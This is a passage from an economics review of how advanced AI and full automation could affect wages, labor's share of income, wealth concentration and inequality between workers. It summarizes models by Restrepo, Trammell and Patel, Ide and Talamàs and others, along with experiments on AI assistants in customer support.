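Who receives the income in the long run also depends on the last few percent of tasks. If machines can never do the last 3 percent, labor's share of income eventually rises to 100 percent, because everything else becomes almost free. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do every task, the labor share falls to zero. In an intermediate case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, labor keeps a little under two thirds of income.

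In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same in all three cases for the next 75 years. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, says one advantage of such a delay is that it may give people time to deal with inequality.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, removes the permanent weak links. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite cost in compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work:

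work done = human labor + compute used / α

Here α is the amount of compute needed to do the work of one worker, including the machinery and energy for physical work. The model adds the human and machine parts together, as Korinek and Stiglitz's does, but α can be enormous for some work. Using computers for that work may be wasteful even though they could do it.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount or value of that work does too. His examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount and value of that work stay bounded. He suggests that this kind includes crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

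The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss these definitions in a podcast. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell restates them in standard economic terms. In the simplest models, work is supplementary if its elasticity of substitution with everything else is above 1, and a bottleneck if it is 1 or less.

The assumption that computers can do everything includes work that depends on human contact. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. In *Discussion*, a published reply to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because people watch sports for human struggle and achievement.

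They concede that this may not matter much for growth, since output could still expand without limit if computers did only the tasks that growth requires. In his slides for *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo answers that even if everyone came to value some form of human art immensely, it would provide rising wages for only a few people.

### Why people don't keep essential work to themselves

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage, which economists often cite to reassure workers, offers no such reassurance for bottleneck work. A country that is worse at producing everything still gains from trade if it specializes in what it is relatively least bad at. By the same reasoning, AI might do some kinds of work and leave others to people. Restrepo's slides use bread and wine to explain why this reasoning fails for bottleneck work.

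In a numerical version of the example, a hundred people can each bake one loaf or make one bottle of wine a day. AI needs one unit of compute for a loaf and ten for a bottle. A meal consists of one loaf and one bottle, and neither is any use without the other.

With 100 units of compute, AI and people can specialize completely with nothing left over. AI bakes 100 loaves and people make 100 bottles of wine, which is enough for 100 meals. If compute grows to 1,200 units and AI still only bakes, there are 1,200 loaves but still 100 bottles, so there are still 100 meals. If AI instead uses 1,000 units to make another 100 bottles and the other 200 to bake 200 loaves, there are 200 meals. AI therefore has to make wine too to increase the number of meals, even though its comparative advantage is still in bread.

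People still specialize. They all make wine, because a bottle saves ten units of compute and a loaf saves only one. But computers now make wine too. This is consistent with the theory of trade, in which a large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods, and its costs then set the price of each.

Work can remain exclusively human if it is supplementary. If people were content to eat more bread with the same 100 bottles of wine, AI might never make wine. The winemakers would keep their jobs, but a bottle could never sell for more than the value of the ten units of compute AI would need to make it, because at a higher price AI would start making wine. Supplementary work can therefore provide stable jobs even if wages don't keep up with the economy.

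### The wage as the price of compute

Once AI does some of every essential kind of work, a worker's contribution is the compute that the worker saves. Output then depends on a simple sum. If all work is a bottleneck:

output = A × (compute + the compute that would replace all workers)

A is now the output of one unit of compute. Before AGI, compute and human skill multiply each other's value, so more compute makes each worker more productive. After AGI, their contributions are only added together. In the example, a meal takes 11 units of compute, so A is 1/11. Replacing all 100 winemakers would take 1,000 units, so the number of meals is (compute + 1,000)/11.

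A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace that worker in the most compute-intensive work they can do. For a winemaker this is 10/11 of a meal, or 0.91, however much compute there is:

| Compute | Meals | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 200 | 91 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 91,000 | 91 | 0.1% |

The wage stays above zero because compute always has another use. But labor's share of income tends to zero, and the rest goes to the owners of compute.

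Restrepo estimates the computing power of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the low end, replacing 4 billion workers would take 4 × 10^25 operations per second. With total compute of 10^28, the human share would be roughly 0.4 percent.

That is a long way off. Restrepo says all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21 operations per second, so compute would have to grow ten-million-fold. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace the increase would take about 63 years. The result also depends heavily on how much compute it takes to match a worker. If it took 10^18 operations per second, the human share would be about 29 percent instead of 0.4 percent. Restrepo cites an estimate that 10^54 operations per second might be available in the very long run, and the human share would then be negligible in either case.

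A wage tied to compute can still grow. In a second version of the model, computers also do scientific research, and better technology makes every unit of compute more productive. It makes labor more productive too, because output is now technology times the same sum as before. If compute grows by 20 percent a year, and discoveries get harder at a rate that holds technological progress to 10 percent, Restrepo's formulas imply that wages grow by 10 percent a year and output by 30 percent, so workers become rich while their share of income falls toward zero.

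Benzell and Fradkin doubt that the labor share will get that close to zero within any period worth forecasting. Benzell thinks a very large fall within a century of AGI, for instance from 60 percent to 20 or 5 percent, is more than 90 percent likely, but gives a share below 1 percent less than a 10 percent chance. One reason is that some payments must by definition go to a person. In one Jewish ceremony, for example, the parents of a firstborn son give five silver coins to a member of the priestly family.

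### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. Suppose a representative 1 percent of the workforce moved to a separate zone without AI, where people produced as they did before. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1 percent of the old output, all of which was wages. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their current pay.

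Competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise total output. The workers must therefore now earn at least what they could produce in the zone, which is what they earned before AGI. The argument holds even if no one sets up the zone, as long as it would be possible to do so.

The example gives the same result. Without AI, 100 people make 50 loaves and 50 bottles, and each earns half a meal. With AI that can do everything, each earns 0.91 of a meal. If a bottle of wine took two units of compute instead of ten, the wage would be 0.67. However much compute a loaf or a bottle takes, the wage never falls below 0.5.

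But the proof starts from an economy with no compute or automation, and today's economy has long had both. Suppose AI has learned to bake but not to make wine, and there are 1,200 units of compute. Bread is so plentiful that it costs nothing, and each winemaker earns a full meal. When AI learns to make wine, output doubles from 100 meals to 200, but the wage falls from 1 meal to 0.91, or to 0.67 if a bottle takes only two units of compute. Workers are still better off than they would be without any automation, but worse off than they were just before AI learned to make wine.

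The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations is a much larger case of the same thing. The wage after full automation, 0.50, is exactly what people would earn in their model if machines could do nothing. Restrepo's theorem is therefore compatible with wages falling 64 percent from their starting level.

Thompson and colleagues make this objection too. They consider it unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation. They have some reason for doubt, because wages have tended to fall when automation has taken over the most expert parts of a job.

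The theorem also covers only total wages. Suppose 50 of the 100 people can only bake and 50 can only make wine, and each earned half a meal before AI. If AI needs one unit of compute to make a loaf and ten to make a bottle, a baker now earns 0.09 meals and a winemaker 0.91. Total wages are still 50 meals, but the bakers have lost more than 80 percent of their income.

Finally, the zone must not need anything that the AI economy has made more expensive, such as land in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. Restrepo admits that his argument fails if it does, but he thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and even land. He adds that wages and the returns on such resources would still rise in total, though a worker who owns no land could still be worse off.

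Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as a possible constraint. Benzell compares the proof to the old idea that anyone can walk into the forest and cut some wood, but a powerful enough AI might take the wood first. Even so, he estimates a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and reading Restrepo raised his estimate only to 71 percent.

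The models also assume competitive pay, meaning that workers earn their marginal product. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change how the economy distributes income, in which case this assumption might no longer hold.

### Smooth and jagged transitions

The long-run wage is the same whichever path the economy takes, but the path matters a great deal to people working during the transition. Restrepo compares two extreme paths.

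In one scenario, the algorithms already exist but compute is scarce. Firms begin to use AI for a kind of work only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, starting with the work that needs the least. Workers leave that work gradually. Total wages rise throughout, but these workers' wages fall for a while, at the same rate as the price of compute, and recover once they have all moved to other work.

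In the other, compute is plentiful but algorithms are missing. As soon as someone finds a way to automate a task, firms adopt it everywhere, and employment in that task drops at once. Wages can jump in either direction. Automating the last task that a group of workers can do always cuts their pay, because they have no other task to move to.

Before that moment, they earn a premium because only they can do work that everybody wants to automate. The winemakers who earn a full meal while AI can only bake are in this position, and they lose part of their pay as soon as AI learns to make wine. If AI had been able to make both from the start, and only compute had been scarce, their wage would have risen from 0.5 to 0.91 without ever reaching 1.

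Jagged transitions can therefore make inequality much worse temporarily, because some workers earn large premiums while others have just lost theirs. Restrepo sees helping workers share these risks as a central policy question.

Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and missing capabilities to limit that of others. They also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The yearly improvement in the performance of standard processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and chip components are approaching the scale of atoms. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown, though they too have theoretical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware.

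If efficiency stops improving, costs rise in proportion to the compute used, and people may remain cheaper than the machines that could replace them. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of visual tasks that computers can already do, such as inspection. It found that for many of these tasks, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

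Slow progress of this kind would mostly delay Restrepo's results. But if compute were so expensive that its total permanently stopped growing, the labor share would settle at some level above zero. In the bread and wine example, with compute stuck at 1,200 units, workers would keep 45 percent of all meals indefinitely.

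## Who owns the machines: Trammell and Patel on wealth after full automation

In Restrepo's model nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so how well people live depends on how much compute they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would become ever more concentrated unless governments redistributed it.

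Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation because the rich save more and earn higher returns. He thought only strong redistribution, or shocks such as wars and spendthrift heirs, interrupted this process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

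### Why fortunes used to limit themselves

As long as production needs people, accumulating more capital lowers the return on it. In the first numerical example of Korinek and Stiglitz's model, with no machine workers, doubling the capital stock would cut the return on each unit by about a third and raise the wage by about a third. So when rich families save a lot, they lower the return on their own wealth and raise everyone else's pay.

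Full automation would end this correction. If machines can do all the work, new machines don't need more people to run them. Their return need not fall as they multiply, and income would depend on who owns them. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. They clarified in January 2026 that people might still work and even earn very high wages.

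Trammell and Patel argue that capital cannot yet do without labor, and part of their evidence is what inventors choose to work on. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 robots that each do one worker's job. Making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient. If capital could already do without labor, inventors would concentrate on improving capital. Most innovations instead save labor, which suggests that labor is still the scarce input.

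### Who owns capital today

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a bank's report that is no longer online. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same rate of return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

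But wealth would not all grow equally productive. Automation should mostly benefit the owners of companies, and company ownership is more concentrated than wealth in general. In 2023 American households' holdings of public stock were divided as follows:

| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

These figures give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 if everyone within each group owns the same amount. Holdings within the richest 1 percent are probably very unequal, so the true coefficient is probably well above 0.90.

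Poorer Americans hold more of their wealth in housing, which makes up about half of what the poorest half own. A cheap house is no use for making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not want to buy it. Most of its price pays for the building or for being near other people, and the land itself is usually cheap. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. So if robot factories and solar farms bid up the price of land, as could happen in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, an ordinary homeowner would have little land to sell.

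A house protects its owner from rising rents, which matters if richer bidders make housing more expensive. But it doesn't provide an income that grows with the economy, and a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

Ordinary savers may be unable to invest in the companies that gain most. Excluding financial companies, private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that loses value if the firm describes it in public. Large investors can pay experts to assess such a firm, but small investors on a stock exchange cannot, so they offer less for its shares. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend, because a firm has little reason to go public if most of the public has no money to invest.

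Small savers can still invest indirectly in private companies. Public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and banks lend depositors' money to private firms. Trammell and Patel also accept that AI could make it easier to value such firms or to pool small savings, but they doubt that the gap in returns would close completely.

### How fortunes diverge

If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same share of income, earned the same return and never suffered a sudden loss, inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Differences in saving would push it higher. Suppose two families each own $1 million, have no income except a 10 percent return on it, and pay no taxes. One saves 80 percent of its income, so its wealth grows by 8 percent a year, while the other saves 40 percent and its wealth grows by 4 percent.

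| Year | Wealth, saving 80% | Wealth, saving 40% | Yearly spending, saving 80% | Yearly spending, saving 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 18 | $4 million | $2 million | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 50 | $47 million | $7 million | $940,000 | $430,000 |
| 100 | $2,200 million | $51 million | $44 million | $3 million |

The ratio between the two fortunes doubles about every 18 years. If the thriftier family also earned 12 percent from better investments, the ratio would double about every 13 years. The thriftier family spends less than the other for the first 29 years, so inequality in spending lags well behind inequality in wealth. Even the less thrifty family ends up 50 times richer than it started. A family that starts with nothing and has no wage to save from still has nothing after a century.

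Who ends up with the wealth also depends on how much risk people are willing to take. The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to stake on a risky bet to maximize long-run growth. Suppose a bet doubles the stake 60 percent of the time and loses it 40 percent of the time. An investor who stakes a fifth of their wealth each time can expect it to grow by about 2 percent per bet in the long run. Staking a twentieth brings growth of less than 1 percent, and someone who stakes two fifths slowly goes broke. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

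Today new fortunes displace old ones because much of the gain from a fast-growing company goes to its founders and early employees. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to fade once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, since whoever owns the AI would also own the new companies.

Families would still lose fortunes through bad luck or extravagance. In the simplest version of the model by Moll and colleagues, these losses happen at random, and the surviving fortunes grow at a rate equal to the yearly chance of loss times capital's share of income. One fortune in 16 survives long enough to double when capital earns a quarter of income, and one in four does when it earns half.

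As the capital share approaches 100 percent, the figure approaches one in two. Each time wealth doubles, half as many families then have that much, so families with between 1 and 2 million own as much in total as those with between 1 and 2 billion, and the pattern continues upward without limit. Random losses alone therefore do not prevent extreme concentration. Families in this model who lose their wealth also have to start again from their wages, which might give them very little after full automation.

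Moll and colleagues simulated a partial automation, that of routine work in the United States. In the long run, households in the bottom half lose 5 to 10 percent of their income from wages and savings, while the richest 0.1 percent gain about 55 percent. Their measure of inequality at the very top rises about 70 percent as much as it actually did, and more slowly. If savers would supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the same automation would raise incomes fairly evenly, by 10 to 18 percent.

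### Countries and generations that start with little

For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers and little equipment. In the production function from Korinek and Stiglitz's model, a country with a quarter as much capital per worker as another offers investors 2.3 times the return. This gives investors a reason to build factories there, which raises wages. Poor institutions and schooling often hinder this, but a country that overcomes them can copy existing methods instead of inventing new ones.

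When machines can run without workers, a large underemployed workforce no longer helps a country attract investment. As a first approximation, Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay in proportion to the capital they own when full automation begins. Some countries can attract investment with natural resources instead, as the Gulf states have with American firms, which are building data centers there because of the oil. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of global income, and foreigners own many of the poorer countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

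The same pattern holds between generations. Young people now save from their wages, and the capital they build up makes the next generation of workers more productive. If wages were too low to save from, young people would depend on what older people gave them. If people also lived much longer, many would be poor for most of their lives and rich only after their parents died, unless parents passed on wealth earlier.

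One large splurge could then ruin a family for good, so Trammell and Patel expect more people to use trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money. Charitable foundations that spend slowly would also own a growing share of the world. US foundations must normally spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but that would barely slow their growth if their investments earned several times as much.

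### The companies that sell AI

So far the owners of machines have earned the ordinary return on capital. Whoever develops or controls a new technology can earn more by charging more than it costs to provide. Korinek and Stiglitz treat this surplus to innovators as a cause of inequality separate from changes in wages and in the returns on other inputs.

History suggests that innovators keep only part of the gains they create. Most of the gains from railroads went to the people who bought and sold the goods they carried, not to railroad owners or engineers. Competition could similarly limit AI companies' profits, but data centers and robots would still earn their owners a normal return, and competition alone would not spread that ownership more widely.

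In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) study the effects of weak competition by modeling a country that buys AI from a single foreign supplier. Firms in one sector pay a fee for access and another for each use. AI replaces all their unskilled workers, who move to the rest of the economy and push down wages there.

In many models, a high price for AI would help these workers because firms would replace fewer of them. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, for example, monopoly slows AI's impact. Athey and Scott Morton get a different result because firms in their model either adopt AI completely or not at all. If the fee rises somewhat, a firm that has replaced its workers doesn't hire them back, but its products become more expensive. Lower wages and higher prices both hurt the displaced workers, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double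 harm".

The access fee harms households even if it leaves the price of each product unchanged, because fewer firms can afford to enter the market. Suppose households spend half their income on the sector that uses AI, and the elasticity of substitution between its products is 3. If the access fee is as large as a firm's other fixed costs, it halves the number of firms. With household income unchanged, the loss of variety alone is equivalent to a 16 percent cut in real income.

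The harm is less certain if the other sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. A higher access fee moves skilled workers out of the AI sector, and unskilled workers may then gain from having more skilled workers to work with. There is also a limit to what the supplier can charge, because AI pushes down the wages of the workers it displaces, and if the fees are too high, firms will go back to the old method and hire them.

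The model applies most directly to countries that import AI. Athey and Scott Morton suggest it may also be a useful approximation for countries with domestic AI companies whose profits go to few people. They point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips and the small number of companies that make leading AI models, though freely available models could force prices down. The fees also take income out of poor countries just when their workers no longer attract investment.

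### Does labor's share have to reach zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution could raise capital's share of income from 30 percent to 70 or 80 percent, but argues that reaching 100 percent takes much stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that machines and people are perfect substitutes, which Albrecht says would make labor worthless. That doesn't follow, because in Korinek and Stiglitz's model people and machine workers are perfect substitutes and earn the same positive wage. Labor's share disappears in that model only as the number of machines grows.

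In Trammell and Patel's scenario, capital keeps growing until it dwarfs labor. This requires the return on one more machine to always exceed a hurdle rate, which compensates savers for waiting and for the value the machine loses each year. Albrecht argues that this loss could be large. Physical wear might take 5 percent a year, but fast progress also makes last year's AI hardware obsolete, which could bring the total loss to 30 percent. Adding 3 percent for savers' impatience gives a hurdle rate of 33 percent.

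When capital and labor are gross substitutes, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates but never drops below a certain floor. If the floor is above the hurdle, capital keeps growing. If it is below, growth stops at a finite amount of capital. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the standard production function gives a simple rule for where it stops:

capital share = floor return / hurdle rate

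With a hurdle of 33 percent and a floor of 20 percent, the capital share stops at 61 percent. With a floor of 25 percent it stops at 76 percent, and with a floor of 33 percent or more it goes to 100 percent. Korinek and Suh's simulations assume that each unit of capital produces 50 percent of its value every year, which is above the hurdle. Their alternative of 30 percent is below it, but would still leave labor only 9 percent of income.

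Under the rule, every floor above a threshold leads to no labor share, so this outcome is not the knife-edge Albrecht describes. Obsolescence also weakens the argument it is supposed to support. Hardware becomes obsolete because the same money buys a better machine next year. If a machine of a given quality becomes 25 percent cheaper each year, its owner loses 25 percent of its value a year. But a new dollar then buys a third more machine, so the floor return on new investment also rises by a third a year. Starting from 20 percent, that return passes the 33 percent hurdle after two years. If progress stops, so does obsolescence, and the hurdle falls to 8 percent.

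A more serious obstacle is that extra machines may become less valuable for other reasons. Albrecht notes that consumers may not want much of what the trillionth chip can produce, or that land and energy may run short. But if a shortage of land kept capital's share of income below 100 percent, the rest would go mainly to landowners, not workers. Trammell and Patel themselves expect natural resources to earn nearly all income in the very long run, once people have filled the available space with solar panels and factories.

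Income would be very unequal even if capital did not earn all of it. If capital earned 70 percent of income and all of it were divided as US public stock is now, the richest 1 percent would receive 38 percent of national income from capital alone, and the poorest half would receive less than 1 percent. But the poorest half would still earn wages, which would put a floor under their incomes that Trammell and Patel's fully automated economy may not provide. Albrecht's middle course is therefore much better for people without savings, although it would still make the economy far more unequal than it is today. It also matters for policy, because Albrecht argues that the global capital tax Trammell and Patel favor would lower wages for as long as people still earn them.

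### Does inequality matter when everyone is rich?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht's model misses the point because it focuses on how easily capital can replace labor, when in the world being discussed it already has. Mowshowitz agrees that ever-growing inequality follows from the essay's assumptions, but considers several of them implausible. The essay assumes that people, rather than AI systems, will still own the capital, and that governments and courts will protect property rights however large the fortunes become. If either assumption fails, today's investors may have little to pass on.

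If the assumptions hold, Mowshowitz doubts that inequality would be much of a problem, because someone who no longer ages and has a thousand times today's wealth would have little reason to mind that another person owns a galaxy. The galaxy example comes from Patel, who predicts in a note on Trammell's newsletter that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will control all the galaxies. According to Mowshowitz, Patel considers such a gap hard to justify even if everyone else could have $10 million a year.

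They disagree about values as well as economics. In the two-family example, the family that falls behind has $3 million a year to spend after a century. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether one cares only about absolute living standards or also about relative shares. The family with no capital is worse off by either standard if it has lost its wages. Mowshowitz accepts that such people would need government transfers or charity to survive, and criticizes those who expect markets alone to provide for them. The cost could be small compared with total wealth. If output per person had grown 50-fold, paying everyone today's average income would take 2 percent of output.

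Whether the owners would agree to pay even 2 percent depends on political power, and Mowshowitz thinks the best reason to worry about inequality is that wealth can be converted into power. Trammell and Patel see the danger too, since a ruling group with an army of robots would not need popular support. But they don't think people must be economically necessary to keep a say in government. They compare political power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people who wanted to stay fit had to exercise on purpose. Citizens of an automated economy would similarly have to design institutions that keep power widely shared.

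Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might still have some bargaining power because even those the economy doesn't need may be able to do a great deal of damage. AI could increase that ability, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. Mowshowitz doubts that such threats would work for long, because people's share of the capacity for violence would shrink along with their share of capital.

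## AI assistants at work: which workers gain

The models so far mostly describe machines that take over people's work. AI can also help people do their jobs, which is the mildest form of human enhancement. In most experiments with AI assistants, the least skilled workers improve the most. But these experiments measure workers' output, which is only one of the things that affect wages.

### Experiments with AI assistants

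*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents working for a large software company. An AI assistant followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the study could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

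The likely reason is that a language model learns from examples, so it can pick up what the best agents do and suggest it to everyone else. After they started using the tool, low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones. Some of the improvement lasted even when the software failed, which means agents had learned from it. But the study covers one company, and its data don't include wages or hiring.

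*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with customer service agents who handle problems such as refunds and late deliveries. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. On average, agents worked faster and customers gave them better ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days.

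Weaker agents again gained the most, but the gap between agents narrowed partly because the best fifth got worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted support again. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues doubt that the best agents trusted the AI too much, because those agents used it less than others did and were more skeptical of it.

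People who do the same job at the same company tend to have similar levels of education, so studies within one company are a poor test of whether AI can make up for less schooling. For *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues therefore ran an experiment online, outside any firm, with 1,174 adults. All participants worked on a realistic business problem, but only a randomly chosen group could use AI.

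Without AI, the more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the more educated group did better than about 71 percent of the less educated group. Both groups improved with AI, but the gap shrank by three quarters, to 0.139 standard deviations. At that gap, the average person in the more educated group did better than about 56 percent of the less educated group.

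The gap was still there when participants did a follow-up exercise without AI. Cruces and colleagues conclude that AI narrowed the difference in what people could produce but not in their underlying skills. The support agents had much longer to learn from their AI assistant, which may be why some of their improvement lasted.

Skilled workers may gain more when using AI well requires judgment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with tasks it could handle but could make their work worse on tasks it couldn't. Workers who can tell these tasks apart have an advantage. Some evidence also suggests that employers use AI in ways that favor skilled workers. One study found that after ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for entry-level office jobs declined while those for executives increased.

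### Passing problems up a hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that these findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of AI. The experiments tested AI that advises a worker, while employers may be planning for AI that does the work itself. In the paper's model, an AI is autonomous if it can work without a person, but it has no goals or property of its own.

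The model describes firms in which people pass problems up a hierarchy. Each person can solve a share *z* of the problems that come up, and each solved problem yields one unit of output. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try every problem first. When they get stuck, they ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver, who spends a fraction *h* of their own time on each question whether or not they know the answer. The number of workers that one solver can support is:

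n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If each question takes half of a solver's time (*h* = 0.5), a solver can support two workers who know nothing, or about 13 who can solve 85 percent of problems on their own. The hierarchy lets experts spend their time only on hard cases.

Firms can then rent AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing capacity is plentiful, so there are always more AI agents than humans need. If AI can only advise, the surplus sits idle and competition drives the price of advice to zero. If AI can work alone, the surplus produces output, and anyone who wants an agent's advice must pay what the agent could have earned by working alone.

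One of their illustrations has an even spread of knowledge among people, *h* = 0.5 and an AI that can solve 85 percent of problems. If there are as many AI agents as people, the model's equations give:

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of those who know as much as the AI | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Average pay | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
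| AI that can only advise | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AI that can work alone | 0.43 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 1.56 |

The least knowledgeable person can't solve any problem without help. Before AI, more than half of this person's output goes to the solver. An AI that can only advise solves 85 percent of the problems for free, so the person keeps the whole output of 0.85. If the AI can also work alone, half of its time is worth 0.425, and the person keeps only the remaining 0.425.

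AI that works alone gives the most knowledgeable person, who can solve every problem, a cheap team. This expert can supervise about 13.3 AI agents, which would solve 11.3 problems without help. The expert solves the remaining two and earns 2.00. Before AI, the expert also had time for two questions but earned only 1.58, because good human workers were scarce and the expert had to pay them more than they could have produced alone. When AI gives free advice, workers can demand even more, and the expert's pay falls to 1.24.

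People who know exactly as much as the AI lose in both cases. They used to earn 1.00 as solvers, but now they compete with either free AI advice or AI agents that anyone can rent for 0.85.

Output is higher when AI can work alone because no computing capacity sits idle. In this example, almost all the extra output goes to the owners of that capacity, who receive 0.85 of the 1.56. Average pay rises by only 3 percent, compared with 26 percent when AI can only advise. A rule against autonomous AI would make most workers in this example better off but cut output by almost half. Without the rule, the extra output would be more than enough to compensate those workers if the owners of computing capacity could be made to share it.

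A less capable autonomous AI is worse for the least knowledgeable workers. If it can solve only 42.5 percent of problems, they earn 0.27, a quarter less than without AI, while the most knowledgeable still earn 2.00. The best solvers now supervise AI agents, so the remaining human workers have to get help from people who know less. Ide and Talamàs see signs of this in investment banks, where junior analysts have less contact with senior partners as AI takes over work that used to involve them.

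The model assumes there are always more problems worth solving. If computing capacity outgrew the supply of problems, everyone who knew less than the AI would lose their job. Experts would lose too if the AI could solve everything. Advice is free only because AI companies compete. A company without rivals could charge for it and keep much of the workers' gain, as in Athey and Scott Morton's model of a single foreign supplier.

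Customer support already uses AI both to advise workers and to automate their work. The support agents in the experiments had an AI adviser, while the payments company Klarna used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 customer-service jobs, according to Ide and Talamàs.

### From output to pay

Even when AI only advises, a narrower productivity gap between workers doesn't guarantee higher pay. Suppose a novice resolves two issues an hour and an expert three, and competition sets their pay at $10 per issue, so they earn $20 and $30 an hour. An AI assistant then raises the novice's output by 30 percent, to 2.6 issues an hour, and leaves the expert's unchanged. The novice will earn $26 an hour only if the rate stays at $10.

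But the rate may fall below $10. Customers don't have more problems just because agents solve them faster, and the assistant lets more people do the job well. If the rate falls to $7.50, the novice earns $19.50 and the expert $22.50. The expert's lead shrinks from 50 percent to 15 percent, and both earn less than before.

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) studies this effect across the whole economy. Part of the pay in skilled occupations reflects how few people qualify for them. If AI helps nurse practitioners make diagnoses, or paralegals draft documents that used to require a lawyer, more people can compete for the work, which pushes pay down. But AI also makes these workers more productive, which pushes their pay up.

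Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate more than 19,000 work tasks by the expertise they require with and without AI. They found the largest productivity gains in occupations that require the most expertise. The number of people AI could newly qualify for an occupation also rises with the expertise required, but it drops sharply for the most demanding occupations because few people come close to meeting the requirements even with AI.

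In the simulation, pay therefore rises sharply in the most expert occupations. In upper-middle occupations, new competition offsets much of the productivity gain. Low-paid occupations gain little productivity, but their wages rise because some workers leave for better jobs. Overall, inequality between occupations increases. In a version where AI only makes it easier to change occupations, inequality falls by about 9 percent in the long run, with most of the decline in the first nine years.

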